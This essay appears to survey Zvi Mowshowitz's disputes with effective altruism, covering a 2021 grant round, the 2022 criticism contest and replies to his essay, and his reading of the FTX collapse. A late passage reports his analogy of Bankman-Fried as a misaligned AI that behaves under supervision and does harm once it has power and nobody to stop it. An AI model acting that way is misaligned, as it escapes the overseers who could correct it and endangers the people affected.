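# Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism of effective altruism and his support for AI safety

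## Mowshowitz, effective altruism and AI safety funding before 2022

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, deals mostly with artificial intelligence. He thinks advanced AI may kill everyone. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many people in it share his fear, and EA donors have paid for much of the work meant to prevent such a catastrophe. But Mowshowitz has said for years that he is not an effective altruist. He rejects much of the movement's moral outlook and thinks the way its institutions hand out money rewards the wrong things.

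Mowshowitz came to the subject as an essayist. For many years he wrote articles twice a week about the card game Magic: The Gathering, and by 2021 he was posting regularly on Covid-19 while holding a job and raising children. He had also written *Moral Mazes*, a book-length series on how life inside large organisations affects the people who rise in them. In 2023 he began the weekly AI posts for which most readers now know him. That December, in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz (2023) told new subscribers that the primary version of his writing was on Substack.

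He also posts on LessWrong, the site at the centre of the rationalist community. The site's writers and readers care about reasoning well, and many of them worried about AI long before the public did. The community overlaps with EA but is distinct from it, and outsiders often confuse the two. For instance, a critical essay on EA in The New Atlantis counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and helped found AI safety research, among EA's leaders.

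### How effective altruism came to fund AI safety

*Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes effective altruism (EA) as a movement for finding the highest-impact ways to help. In its early years, EA focused mostly on global poverty. A donor could compare what it cost a charity to save a life with malaria nets against what it cost another charity to save one, and give to the cheaper one. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, became known for such comparisons.

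The same habit of comparison led part of the movement to focus on future people. Many EAs reasoned that if a life counts equally wherever a person lives, it should also count equally whenever they live, and that the people who might live in the future vastly outnumber those alive now. An existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's value, threatens all of those people. By this reasoning, a small reduction in the chance of extinction can do more good than a great deal of present relief. Advanced AI seemed to many EAs to be the largest such risk and one that few others were working on, so they funded AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe.

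A few wealthy donors mattered a great deal in this small field. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn had offered him $200,000 to distribute to charitable organisations however he saw fit, ideally with the survival and flourishing of civilisation in mind.

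### One funding round from the inside

In the second half of 2021, Mowshowitz served as one of six "recommenders" who decided how the Survival and Flourishing Fund would distribute $9.6 million. That December he published a very long account of the experience, *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*.

SFF has no formal tie to EA, and Mowshowitz noted that the person who runs it does not identify as an effective altruist. Yet most of the money in the round went to applicants who explicitly branded themselves as EA, and by his account the other recommenders thought largely in EA terms. He therefore treated the round as evidence of how EA distributes money generally. His evidence was one participant's view of one round, although few critics of the movement get such access.

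Tallinn picked the recommenders, partly at random from a list of people he thought would do well. They met four times and read applications in between. For each applicant, a recommender entered the value of the first dollar, the point past which more dollars would be useless, and the bend of the curve between the two. If the recommender left the bend alone, value fell in a straight line:

v(x) = v₀ · (1 − x/N)

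Here v₀ is the value of the first dollar, N is the last useful dollar and x is the amount already granted. Software then divided the money into a virtual budget for each recommender. It took turns spending $1,000 from each budget on whatever that recommender's curves ranked highest, which could include keeping the money for a later round. The funders drew their own curves for how far to defer to each recommender, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*. In the end, the recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least.

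Under these rules, an applicant needed one enthusiastic recommender rather than a majority. Recommenders who thought a project mediocre, or even dangerous, had no effect on its grant unless they changed the enthusiast's mind. The fund had at first let any recommender keep a grant off the public list. Mowshowitz pointed out that recommenders who did not use this veto would appear to endorse the grant, and the group agreed unanimously to give up the veto.

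The curves also favoured applicants who asked for a lot. If a recommender stops giving once the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, a group with N set at $1 million receives $500,000, while an equally good group with N set at $100,000 receives $50,000. Recommenders could bend the curve to compensate, but Mowshowitz thought they clearly had not done so fully. If he wanted a group to get $200,000, the easy way was to set N at $400,000, which required the group to supply some story about what it would do with the rest.

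### What applicants did to please funders

Mowshowitz thought the round had too much money for the number of good, known places to put it. Any one recommender, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. He still held this view three years later, when he recalled in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that he had seen few great opportunities in 2021. Because money was plentiful in that earlier round, the recommenders mostly stopped asking which project was best and asked whether a project was better than nothing. An application had to pass a series of filters but did not need to excite anyone very much.

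Mowshowitz listed ten things that would raise an applicant's grant, and warned that they were not what he wished applicants would do. Some were mechanical, such as applying at all and asking for a large sum with a credible plan to spend it. Others concerned appearances, such as having a legible story of impact (one that others could easily check, measure and argue with), fitting a cause that EA already recognised, and avoiding anything that might make someone uncomfortable. Applicants also benefited from knowing insiders, though not so well that a recommender had to step aside. He thought people would see that several small, concrete successes made a group look competent while a failed ambitious project left it with nothing to show, and would adjust.

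Lack of time made the problem worse. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after one person had spent a few hours looking into them, so recommenders relied on existing reputations. Mowshowitz praised his fellow recommenders as serious and cooperative, and blamed incentives.

His most detailed case was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for cheap ways to keep people fed after a nuclear war. Mowshowitz made his own estimate of its value and was keen to fund it. Others had doubts about its honesty, and the doubts came down to a calculation. By his account ALLFED had taken a range of estimates for the yearly chance of nuclear war, averaged them, and applied the average to every future year. A commenter on LessWrong showed with an example why this goes wrong. Say the yearly risk is either 20% or 1%, with even odds. The average is 10.5%, and compounding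 it over ten years gives

1 − (1 − 0.105)¹⁰ ≈ 0.67

The correct method works out each case separately and then averages:

½ · (1 − 0.8¹⁰) + ½ · (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.49

(The comment itself gives 0.45 because of a misplaced bracket.) Every year without a war is evidence that the true risk is the low one, and the first method leaves that evidence out.

Someone had told ALLFED about the problem, but it had not changed the figure, which probably cost it a good deal of money. Mowshowitz penalized it only moderately. He argued that funders who focus on impact numbers are in effect telling everyone to write down the highest number they can. He added that he would expect to find errors as bad or worse in Open Philanthropy's and GiveWell's analyses, though he had not audited them.

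ALLFED denied that it had made a mistake. It replied that the study it relied on had already adjusted for the absence of accidental launches, so a further correction would count the same evidence twice, and that its overall conclusion held unless several of the most important assumptions turned out unfavorably at once. Dave Denkenberger of ALLFED then spent several hours on the phone with Mowshowitz, and the group lowered its estimate. Mowshowitz was satisfied and concluded that ALLFED had left the number alone because it had not understood the error. This explanation is to ALLFED's credit, but it makes the case weaker evidence for his larger point, because if the group was confused, pressure to inflate numbers may have played little part.

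### His verdict on the AI safety applicants

Mowshowitz called AI safety by far the most important cause, but the AI safety funding applications made him despair. He attributed their weakness partly to the fact that obviously good projects probably already had funding. Several groups seemed to him to be writing the same paper over and over, about AI developers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who must each choose whether to pay for safety or skip it. He granted that officials might listen only after reading the right paper in the right format many times, but he did not expect much to come of it. He was also unenthusiastic about "field building" when it meant more people with AI safety in their job titles and no plausible way for that to make AI safer.

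Mowshowitz was excited about the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians working on what they considered the hardest and most important problems, even though they did not share his view of the danger. He also backed the grant for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He considered only one funded organisation actively harmful, the AI Objectives Institute, which he read as an attempt to use AI to enforce a political agenda. One of its co-founders replied in the LessWrong comments that the group was trying hard to avoid such an agenda, had over-emphasised one strand of its thinking in its first publications, and wanted to reduce the failures of regulators as well as those of markets. Mowshowitz answered that, if so, its communications were highly misleading, and he agreed to a call.

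He suggested that the fund let recommenders enter negative numbers, visible to the other recommenders, for projects they thought harmful. He wanted it to pay first for the groups that most recommenders would support on their own, so that nobody had to manoeuvre over who paid. He also wanted paid staff to investigate every applicant before the recommenders began. A commenter agreed, having long hoped that EA's volunteer grantmakers would try this. He urged outsiders to apply, and had himself brought in Emergent Ventures India, which had no EA insiders and did not use EA vocabulary. It is part of the economist Tyler Cowen's programme of grants to promising individuals.

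### Money, power and the case against altruism as a whole way of life

Two applicants proposed to use the money to raise more money, one by persuading company founders to pledge future donations and the other by courting heirs. The recommenders turned both down because the expected return looked poor. Mowshowitz had a different objection. He thought it deeply suspicious when people who set out to do good conclude that they and others like them need more money or power. Few of the other recommenders seemed to share this objection, which troubled him almost as much as funding the proposals would have.

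One commenter objected that plenty of entrepreneurs get rich first and do good later, and that Elon Musk might never have found backing for SpaceX without PayPal. Another tried to reconstruct Mowshowitz's argument but was unconvinced, seeing the dangers as real but manageable. Mowshowitz replied that they were not manageable, or only slightly. He argued that pursuing power changes a person's habits, friends and sense of what is normal, that the power tends to end up with whoever wanted it most, and that a field that grows this way becomes something different. He still accepted that money and power are very useful, so he advised people to be wary of pursuing them, not to avoid it entirely. He based his argument on his *Moral Mazes* series and on intuitions he said he found hard to share, and a single grant round could hardly test it.

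A third commenter raised Lightcone Infrastructure as an awkward exception. Mowshowitz admired Lightcone, the team behind LessWrong, for wanting to give people doing useful work free offices, meals and help with errands. The commenter asked whether funding Lightcone meant giving money to a community of people like him. Mowshowitz had partly conceded the point in the post, where he said that a conflict of interest had kept him from voting on Lightcone and that, on reflection, he thought this was right.

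Mowshowitz's worry about power was part of a broader moral disagreement, which he sketched in his replies. He argued that people who feel obliged to do the most good, but don't know how, tend to decide they should gather money and influence, and then value everything else only as a means to that end. In his view, most of what makes the world better comes from people building and running things that others want, and those who see such work only as a source of donations misjudge where value comes from. He called Amazon the best charity in the world, and said that if Jeff Bezos had cared only about the world, he should have stayed to run it. He also thought that people who hold the narrower view have to justify everything they do with a story about its impact, and that this damages them.

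He was more hopeful about Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He wrote that Bankman-Fried had made his money quickly and "by being right rather than navigating social dynamics".

The organiser of a college EA group objected, fairly, that roughly none of this touches the movement's actual principles. The student said that by the standard account EA has no moral framework of its own beyond a tentative concern for welfare, and asked which framework Mowshowitz meant to reject. The answer would be valuable, the student added, because someone far from the organisations could not infer much from his worry alone. Mowshowitz said he had left out the details on purpose, so that readers would reason from what he had seen and not from his verdict. He gave a fuller answer in 2022, listing 21 assumptions that he thought EA took for granted.

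## The 2022 criticism contest and the replies to his essay

Mowshowitz published the list in an essay about the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which offered prizes for criticism of the movement. (Red teaming means looking for the strongest case against a plan or belief.) Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), who worked in EA, announced the contest on 1 June 2022. They planned to give out $100,000, with $20,000 for each winner, $5,000 for each runner-up and $1,000 for each honourable mention. They said they might add another $100,000 for work likely to change EA's course very significantly. Anyone could enter, with or without ties to EA. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Bankman-Fried's fortune, provided the money.

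The organisers wanted to reward entries according to how much they changed a judge's mind about something important. They also planned to look for entries that were critical, important, constructive, legible, aware of existing replies, novel and focused. There were thirteen judges, including the three organisers. Four judges worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism or sat on its board, and another was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff.

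Mowshowitz first criticised the announcement on Twitter that June. The thread grew into an argument about EA's central ideas, and Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, took part at length. Ben Hoffman, a long-standing critic of GiveWell, disputed the arithmetic behind the idea that donors have many cheap chances to save lives. Mowshowitz thought the discussion worth keeping, so he compiled it into a post with almost no commentary of his own. A LessWrong reader replying to the post pointed out that the contest only accepted work written since late March, which ruled out excellent older criticism. The reader argued that people writing to the judges' timetable would be more likely to share EA's assumptions and suggest small changes.

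Many people had answered his original tweet by asking what exactly was wrong with the announcement. In July he replied with a long essay, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, and entered it in the contest.

### What he thought EA would not question

Mowshowitz began the essay by saying he was glad that the contest existed and that it paid well. But he thought EA mainly welcomed criticism that accepts the movement's basic assumptions and disputes how people apply them. In his experience, EAs discouraged fundamental criticism, which rejects one or more of those assumptions, and treated it as a mistake. He listed the assumptions as he saw them and gave his verdict on each.

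| Assumption | What it holds | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope sensitivity | Helping two is twice as good as helping one | Agrees |
| Effectiveness | Do what works | Agrees |
| Existential risk | Losing all value in the universe would be extremely bad | Agrees |
| Grace | Nobody fully lives up to this list, and that is acceptable | Agrees |
| Quantification | Emphasise what people can see and measure | Disputes the degree |
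| Intentionality | Plan your life around its impact | Disputes the degree |
| Obligation | We owe the future a great deal, perhaps everything | Disputes the degree |
| Self-recommending | Believe in the movement and its methods | Disputes the degree |
| Utilitarianism | Other moral theories are at best mistakes | Strongly disagrees |
| Importance of suffering | Suffering is the bad and happiness is the good | Strongly disagrees |
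| Bureaucracy | Hand out money through applications and grants to organisations | Strongly disagrees |
| Altruism | The best way to do good is to act selflessly | Strongly disagrees |
| Coordination | Working together beats competing | Strongly disagrees |
| Selflessness | Value yourself, your family and your neighbours no more than others | Strongly disagrees |
| Evangelicalism | It is good to convert people and bring in resources | Strongly disagrees |
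| Reputation | EA should largely aim to protect its reputation | Strongly disagrees |
| Modesty | Ignore topics that are not neglected, and often trust the consensus | Strongly disagrees |
| Sacrifice | Set a good example and waste nothing | Strongly disagrees |
| Judgment | Falling short of this list is morally bad | Strongly disagrees |
| Veganism | People who are not vegan are not serious, or worse | Strongly disagrees |
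| Totalization | Things outside the framework have no value | Strongly disagrees |

He was enthusiastic about most of the four he accepted. He called effectiveness "insanely great" and thought people almost never took scope sensitivity far enough. His support for grace was more conditional, since he thought anyone who held the rest of the list would badly need it. He wanted more of the four whose degree he disputed than most people do, but less than EAs do.

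Mowshowitz suspected that a shorter list would do, since he disagreed with so much of this one. He was confident that the shorter list would begin with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one producing the greatest total well-being. But he put off making the case against utilitarianism because he didn't know how to write it effectively and didn't feel he had permission to. One LessWrong reader had thought "utilitarianism" meant only that a person can rank every uncertain outcome consistently, and was confused by his rejection of it until others explained the usual meaning.

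Some of what the organisers wrote fits poorly with his reading. Vaintrob and colleagues invited philosophical critiques, told newcomers they were welcome to make broad criticisms of EA, and said they did not want a performance of open-mindedness. But in the same answer to newcomers, they said focused critiques from a person's own field were especially likely to be novel. Mowshowitz conceded in advance that a literal reader could deny the message he found in the text. He thought tone and emphasis conveyed it, and that nobody had put it there deliberately. He went through the criteria almost word by word to show it.

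### Why he objected to asking for solutions

His reading of the "constructive" criterion is the clearest example of his method. The organisers said they would be most interested in arguments for "some specific, realistic action or change of belief". They added that just pointing out a problem was fine, but suggesting a concrete improvement was even better.

Mowshowitz thought the request for a proposed solution did not belong on the list. He could see how being novel or legible might help an entry change a judge's mind, but a proposed solution does not make the problem more likely to be real. He recognised the request from workplaces, where people learn not to bring the boss a problem without a solution. He considered this one of the biggest reasons errors go uncorrected.

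The organisers reassured entrants that an entry might only change what people believe and that it was "fine" to report a problem, so they had evidently seen the danger. But they also asked for something specific, realistic and concrete, and Mowshowitz thought entrants would notice which kind of entry the organisers preferred. A proposal to fix an EA programme with a certain adjustment easily meets that criterion. Someone who thinks the programme doesn't work and should stop, but doesn't know what should replace it, can't meet it and may decide not to enter, even though the problem they found may be more important.

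Mowshowitz agreed that pointing out a problem is more useful when a solution comes with it. But he argued that finding a fault and fixing it are different jobs, and that red teaming is meant to find faults. If people may only report problems they can solve, the rest stay hidden. He also thought critics needed no encouragement to offer solutions, because everyone already knows how much audiences like them.

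He would have preferred to delete the criterion. If it had to be replaced, he would have called the new one "explicit" and asked entrants to state which important beliefs should change. He wrote that it would also help if they could say how behaviour should change as a result, including what people should stop doing altogether, though even this replacement made him nervous.

The argument depends on how entrants read a few mild sentences, and the organisers had also said that an entry need not meet every criterion. But the judges' published comments on the winners lend it some support. They thought Michael Nielsen's critique of EA was weaker because he offered no alternative to the movement. They found many of Tyler Alterman's recommendations vague, and complained that Mowshowitz's essay made few concrete recommendations that EAs were likely to find actionable. One judge speculated that entries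 were less likely to contain crisp advice the more they attacked EA's foundations, because doing either takes a lot of work. If so, rewarding crisp advice tends to put fundamental criticism at a disadvantage, whatever the judges intend. All three entries won prizes anyway.

### His objections to the scoring and the judges

Mowshowitz's simpler complaint about the seven virtues as a whole was that, if the organisers wanted to reward changed minds, the judges could ask themselves whether their minds had changed. He compared two teachers who set an essay on population ethics. One takes off marks for the wrong font and margins, while the other asks for a clear, well-justified position and says four or five pages will probably be enough. He thought the organisers had written like the first teacher. The virtues might be good advice for writers, but judges who scored them separately would count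 them twice and reward entries that only looked like good criticism.

He did not notice that the judges all seemed to be EA insiders until someone raised it in the Twitter discussion. A commenter on the announcement had also asked whether the organisers had considered judges from outside EA. One of the judges answered that an entry EAs could not understand was unlikely to improve EA. Mowshowitz partly agreed, since only insiders can say whether an entry has changed an insider's mind. But he thought an all-insider panel was a serious problem if the judges were really going to score virtues. The panel also discouraged people who knew EAs would not want to hear what they had to say.

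He stated how confident he was in his claims, as the organisers had requested. He was almost certain how most of the individual phrases had affected him, and almost as certain that the wording as a whole would make the entries less important. He was somewhat less sure that each phrase affected other people in the same way. He was highly confident that the announcement discouraged important criticism and that this reflected a wider problem in EA. He wrote that he would be most likely to change his mind if he learned that he had repeatedly misjudged how other people read such things. He offered only his own reactions, though a survey of possible entrants could have tested how others read the announcement.

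His main recommendation was that the judges ignore the virtues and judge entries by whether they changed minds, which the rules still allowed. He wanted EA to keep paying for criticism and to ask openly for fundamental criticism. He thought large panels drift towards consensus, so he would have given decisions to small groups or individuals who saw things differently. He also urged anyone who awards grants, prizes or jobs to work out what their process encourages people to become, much as he had after his round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

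### Who won

The organisers announced the results on 1 October 2022. They had received 341 entries and split $120,000 among 31 of them. The top prizes went to a pair of papers on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, a review of a well-known forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and a new framework for population ethics. Nobody received the extra $100,000. Mowshowitz got an honourable mention and $1,000. He had set up a prediction market on whether he would win at least a second prize, but did not win one.

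The judges liked that he used a concrete target, their own contest, to get at unspoken assumptions. They found the essay long and a bit convoluted, and many disagreed with what it said about criticism. They also acknowledged that they all had a conflict of interest in judging it.

A later writer on the EA Forum read the summaries of the 31 winners and counted only four that criticised effective altruism itself. The four were Nielsen's and Alterman's essays, a list of critiques that Abraham Rowe wanted to read, and a piece about disillusionment with EA. Together they received $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. Mowshowitz's essay was not among them because it criticised the contest rather than the movement.

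Four is probably too low for Mowshowitz's purposes, because the writer was looking for criticism that might make committed EAs think less of the movement, or even leave. Mowshowitz was asking whether EA would reward people who reject its basic assumptions. Lukas Gloor, one of the top winners, arguably did reject them. He won $20,000 for arguing that morality requires everyone to meet a minimum standard, roughly "don't be a jerk", and that what people do beyond it is largely up to them. This conflicts with the idea that everyone must produce the greatest total well-being. The judges also said they had let challenges to EA's basic frameworks win when a few judges felt strongly, even if others were unsure, which partly addresses Mowshowitz's worry about consensus.

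Most of the winning entries criticized effective altruism from within its own framework, as Mowshowitz had predicted. The judges may have passed over fundamental criticism, or they may have received little of it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the judges did not publish a full list of the roughly 60 finalists. There is a little evidence that some people chose not to enter. One reader considered entering but was put off for the reasons Mowshowitz gave. Another later wrote that they had wanted to submit a fundamental critique but doubted it would be welcome, and pointed to his essay, which may therefore have helped to discourage the kind of entry he wanted.

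### Scott Alexander's opposite view

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was already editing the best-known reply, *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), when Mowshowitz published his essay. Alexander had expected someone to accuse EA of accepting only harmless criticism, and was arguing against that view. He then added a note that someone had now written "this inevitable thing", and told readers not to make much of its details.

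Alexander thought EAs enjoyed criticism almost too much. A typical careful post on the EA Forum got 25 to 50 upvotes, while a post attacking development aid based on randomised trials got 389. He argued that people would be inclined to believe that EAs only like safe criticism, whether or not it was true, because everyone expects to hear that claim next.

He thought it was false, and used his own profession to explain why. At the American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting, he found many sessions on racism and bias in psychiatry. Psychiatrists will happily agree that their whole field is at fault. But they may take offence if asked why they prescribe s-ketamine, rather than the ordinary mixture called racemic ketamine, for depression that other drugs have not helped. The question suggests that this particular doctor is failing patients and ought to learn about an unfamiliar drug, whereas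 a charge against the whole field doesn't require anyone in particular to do anything.

Alexander saw the same pattern in EA. One post had accused the movement of being too individualistic and relying on "dualist" thinking. He could have predicted its conclusions, and he couldn't name anyone who would lose status if it were right. He contrasted it with Nuño Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice reform grants, which argued that they did much less good than the funder's other grants. That review threatened identifiable people and had an obvious practical consequence, and he thought it made people uncomfortable. He concluded that the idea that powerful people prefer specific criticism was "the exact opposite of the truth". If EA does need new foundations, he argued, people will find them by collecting many specific failures.

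Sempere's review won $5,000 in the contest. The prize is consistent with what both men said, because people can resent a specific criticism and still find it easier to reward than an attack on their whole outlook.

Alexander printed Mowshowitz's answer in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* (2022). Mowshowitz gave nine reasons for writing the essay the way he did, one of which was that it was funny. He had gone through the announcement line by line because he thought concrete examples were better. Any one of his readings might be wrong, he said, but when nearly every paragraph does the same thing, a reader should notice and generalise. He agreed that the psychiatrists were performing, and added that you could put another profession's name in the titles and find the same talks at a different conference. But if you questioned psychiatry itself at the conference,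 rightly or wrongly, he said people would "look at you funny and find a way to ignore you".

This was a good answer, because Alexander had shown only that people are comfortable with sweeping criticism they already agree with. They may still be uncomfortable with criticism that rejects what they actually believe. Mowshowitz's list contains plenty of such criticism, including the rejection of utilitarianism and selflessness.

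One of Alexander's readers compared the contest to the Catholic Church holding an essay contest about its own sins, with small print implying that cardinals would judge the entries by the teachings of Jesus. Anyone who thought the teachings themselves were mistaken would stay away. Alexander liked this analogy and wondered if he had missed something. He then imagined a new pastor who asks for criticism, hoping to hear that the hymns are off-key or that the picnic runs out of food, and is told that there is no God. Alexander thought the pastor could fairly say that he wanted a different kind of criticism, as long as he had made this clear beforehand and had at some point thought responsibly about whether God exists. Alexander admitted that he hadn't checked exactly what the contest asked for.

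By then the disagreement had become quite narrow. Mowshowitz had written that he would have no problem with a fact-checking contest if the organisers called it that. He objected because they had advertised for criticism in general and, as he read them, wanted only a narrower kind. This is very close to the pastor failing to say beforehand what he is looking for.

### What judges and readers made of it

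Several judges responded in public. One, who had read 170 entries, put the essay among the top posts to disagree with. In *What I learned from the criticism contest* (2022), the judge was "really impressed" by the essay's list of assumptions and found only two errors in it, without saying which. The judge thought fundamental criticism rarely changes readers' minds the day they read it, but makes them notice a problem a little more the next time it comes up. After about three years, in the judge's view, they have become different people and forgotten the original post.

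If this is right, it is a problem for Mowshowitz's main recommendation. Judges who consider only whether an entry has changed their minds within a few weeks of the deadline would miss the criticism he most wanted them to reward.

Another judge, who was left-leaning and did not accept the consequentialist ethics common in EA, basically agreed with his criticism of the contest. This judge began as a sceptic but was pleasantly surprised by the entries, though important kinds of critique were still missing. The judge also liked Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA. So at least one supposed insider rejected a central item on the list, and the panel was less uniform than Mowshowitz had assumed.

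The sharpest objection came from a commenter on the EA Forum, who found it "intellectually lazy" for Mowshowitz to announce a strong disagreement with altruism and selflessness without explaining it. The commenter guessed that he might think trying to be selfless is psychologically bad for people, but said EAs already accept that it doesn't suit everyone. The commenter was willing to be persuaded but felt that the essay gave no argument for his view.

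Mowshowitz replied that if he had explained every disagreement, he would never have finished, and the explanations would have taken over the discussion. He found the guess revealing because it was the one most compatible with EA's own assumptions. His real objection was that competition, and wanting good things for the people and places near you, are "features rather than bugs". The benefits of markets were one example of this broader point. He pointed to his earlier post on altruism, which he now thought could have been better.

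The commenter had a point. Mowshowitz rejects thirteen principles in the essay but argues against hardly any of them. The organiser of the college EA group had the same difficulty with this six months earlier. Mowshowitz explains more about his moral views in his Forum reply than in most of the essay, but the reply is a few sentences long and doesn't make clear how much partiality he would allow.

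Mowshowitz later wrote on LessWrong that the essay had been "largely a failed experiment", probably around the end of 2023, when the site's members were voting on the best posts of 2022. It had won a lesser prize, which in a sense proved its point, and he had enjoyed writing it, but he did not think it had changed minds or had lasting value. He still thought it important that EA wants criticism only in narrow, friendly forms, but he would not have bothered to write the essay again.

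After FTX collapsed, a reader replied that the essay had aged incredibly well. The reader said that the contest had done nothing to prevent the collapse, that the top prizes had gone to long, well-formatted essays on familiar topics, and that the judges had ignored an entry that touched on the real problem. That entry argued that EA's dependence on Bankman-Fried's money created conflicts of interest that the movement had failed to identify. It won no prize, but one judge singled it out in the comments on the results as a warning about relying on a few large donors.

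## FTX and what he thought it revealed about EA, 2022 to 2023

Six weeks after the contest results, FTX, whose profits had paid for the prizes, was bankrupt. It was a cryptocurrency exchange where customers also left money on deposit. Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX and owned much of it. He also owned Alameda Research, a trading firm that had been the exchange's first customer.

EA recruited Bankman-Fried before he became a donor. In autumn 2012 the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, told him and a few Harvard students that a person has about 80,000 working hours and could ask how many lives those hours might save. One option was "earning to give", taking a highly paid job and donating the money. Bankman-Fried became a trader at the firm Jane Street, then left and founded Alameda, which was staffed mostly by EAs. In 2021, when he was 29, Forbes put his fortune at $22.5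 billion, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Book review* (2023). His foundation gave large sums to EA's long-term causes.

In November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that Alameda held a large amount of FTT, a token FTX had created that worked much like shares in the exchange. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, said he would sell more than $500 million of FTT. The price fell, customers withdrew about $5 billion, and FTX stopped paying withdrawals because customer deposits had gone to Alameda. Asterisk's *Michael Lewis's Blind Side* puts the fraud at $8 billion. The entire staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried.

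Mowshowitz published *Sadly, FTX* (2022) six days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In October 2023 he followed it with an even longer review of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried. He loved the book but thought Bankman-Fried had fooled Lewis.

Mowshowitz had also worked at Jane Street and knew Bankman-Fried slightly. When Bankman-Fried left the firm, he told Mowshowitz on a walk in the park that he was going to help run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Mowshowitz later concluded that Bankman-Fried had lied to hide his trading plans. Bankman-Fried once came to dinner and tried to get Mowshowitz to break with Ben Hoffman, arguing that Hoffman's criticisms of EA hurt the cause.

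### Betting everything, repeatedly

Mowshowitz's main charge was that Bankman-Fried took expected value "both seriously and literally". The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. EAs use it to compare charities, and most people who use it also set limits on it. They keep their promises, avoid risking everything, and distrust a calculation that recommends something terrible. Mowshowitz called the use of expected value without these limits "naive utilitarianism".

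Bankman-Fried had been open about his views. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it, and would then keep taking it. Mowshowitz did not work through the arithmetic, but an illustrative example with money shows the problem. Suppose a fund stakes everything it has on a bet that doubles the money 51% of the time and loses it all otherwise, and then does so again and again. After n bets:

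average wealth = (0.51 × 2)ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ times the starting sum

chance of having anything left = 0.51ⁿ

After ten bets the average has risen by 22%, but the fund has only about one chance in 840 of still existing. If it survives, it has 1,024 times what it started with, which is enough to raise the average despite all the cases where it has nothing. After a hundred bets the average is more than seven times the starting sum, and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10³⁰. Someone who cares only about the average should still take the next bet.

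Professional gamblers and traders often use the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the stake that makes money grow fastest over a long run of bets. For an even-money bet that wins with probability p, the rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of the bettor's money, which is 2% when p is 51%. Bankman-Fried argued on Twitter for staking more than this. Altruists usually justify larger stakes by arguing that the world's needs are so large that a second billion dollars does nearly as much good as the first.

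Mowshowitz thought this was obvious nonsense for a trading firm, because a firm that runs out of cash cannot make the next trade. Bankman-Fried had also admitted that he had little idea how to spend the money he already had. Alameda borrowed money that lenders could recall at any time, some of it against tokens that FTX could create at will, and bought investments that were hard to sell and likely to fall whenever crypto fell. FTX also gave Binance enough FTT that it could destroy FTX. Mowshowitz thought all this was horrible ethics and also "horrible expected value calculation".

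But if the calculation was so bad, a better one would have ruled out the bets, and a careful utilitarian can disown Bankman-Fried on both counts. A reader on the EA Forum pointed out that Mowshowitz seemed to be warning that the smartest people would see through EA's safeguards, yet his main example was a man whose simplistic model had failed by its own standard. Mowshowitz did not reply there, but his review suggests an answer. He describes Bankman-Fried's calculations as quick guesses that could justify whatever he already wanted to do, and people who override ordinary rules whenever their own estimates favor it will often be relying on guesses like these.

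### How he divided the blame

In 2022, Mowshowitz put most of the blame on the people who committed the fraud. He did not go as far as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that FTX was to blame, not whoever had influenced its founders' morals. Mowshowitz wanted MacAskill to ask how his teaching and his personal support for Bankman-Fried had failed to prevent the fraud, or had even helped to cause it.

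Mowshowitz was harsher a year later in the review, where he wrote that MacAskill had found Bankman-Fried, a bored and brilliant young man with few ordinary motives, given him a single number to maximise, and told him to get rich first. He did not think MacAskill had foreseen the result or would have approved of it. He compared Bankman-Fried to a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. In his account, Bankman-Fried behaved tolerably at Jane Street, where he had close supervision and honest colleagues. The flaws in his goal began to matter in crypto, where he had more power and nobody to stop him. Mowshowitz expected the same of a powerful AI with a similar goal.

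The comparison illustrates his theory well but does little to prove it. Mowshowitz himself describes a man who lied constantly, felt no remorse and gave no thought to the trouble he caused others. Someone like that might have done great harm in pursuit of almost any goal.

He also blamed the movement for how it had handled the money. In 2022 he wrote that FTX had funded nearly anything with good EA branding. By the time of the review he had heard that almost any 19-year-old could get $50,000 to move to Berkeley and think about AI safety, which he thought encouraged fake work and attracted predators. He had made the same complaint about the 2021 grant round, which involved far less money. But he liked the foundation's idea of giving experts a million dollars each to hand out as they saw fit, provided it chose only a few of them. He thought Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment in the AI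 company Anthropic mattered more than all his other EA activities combined, but could not say whether it made human survival more or less likely.

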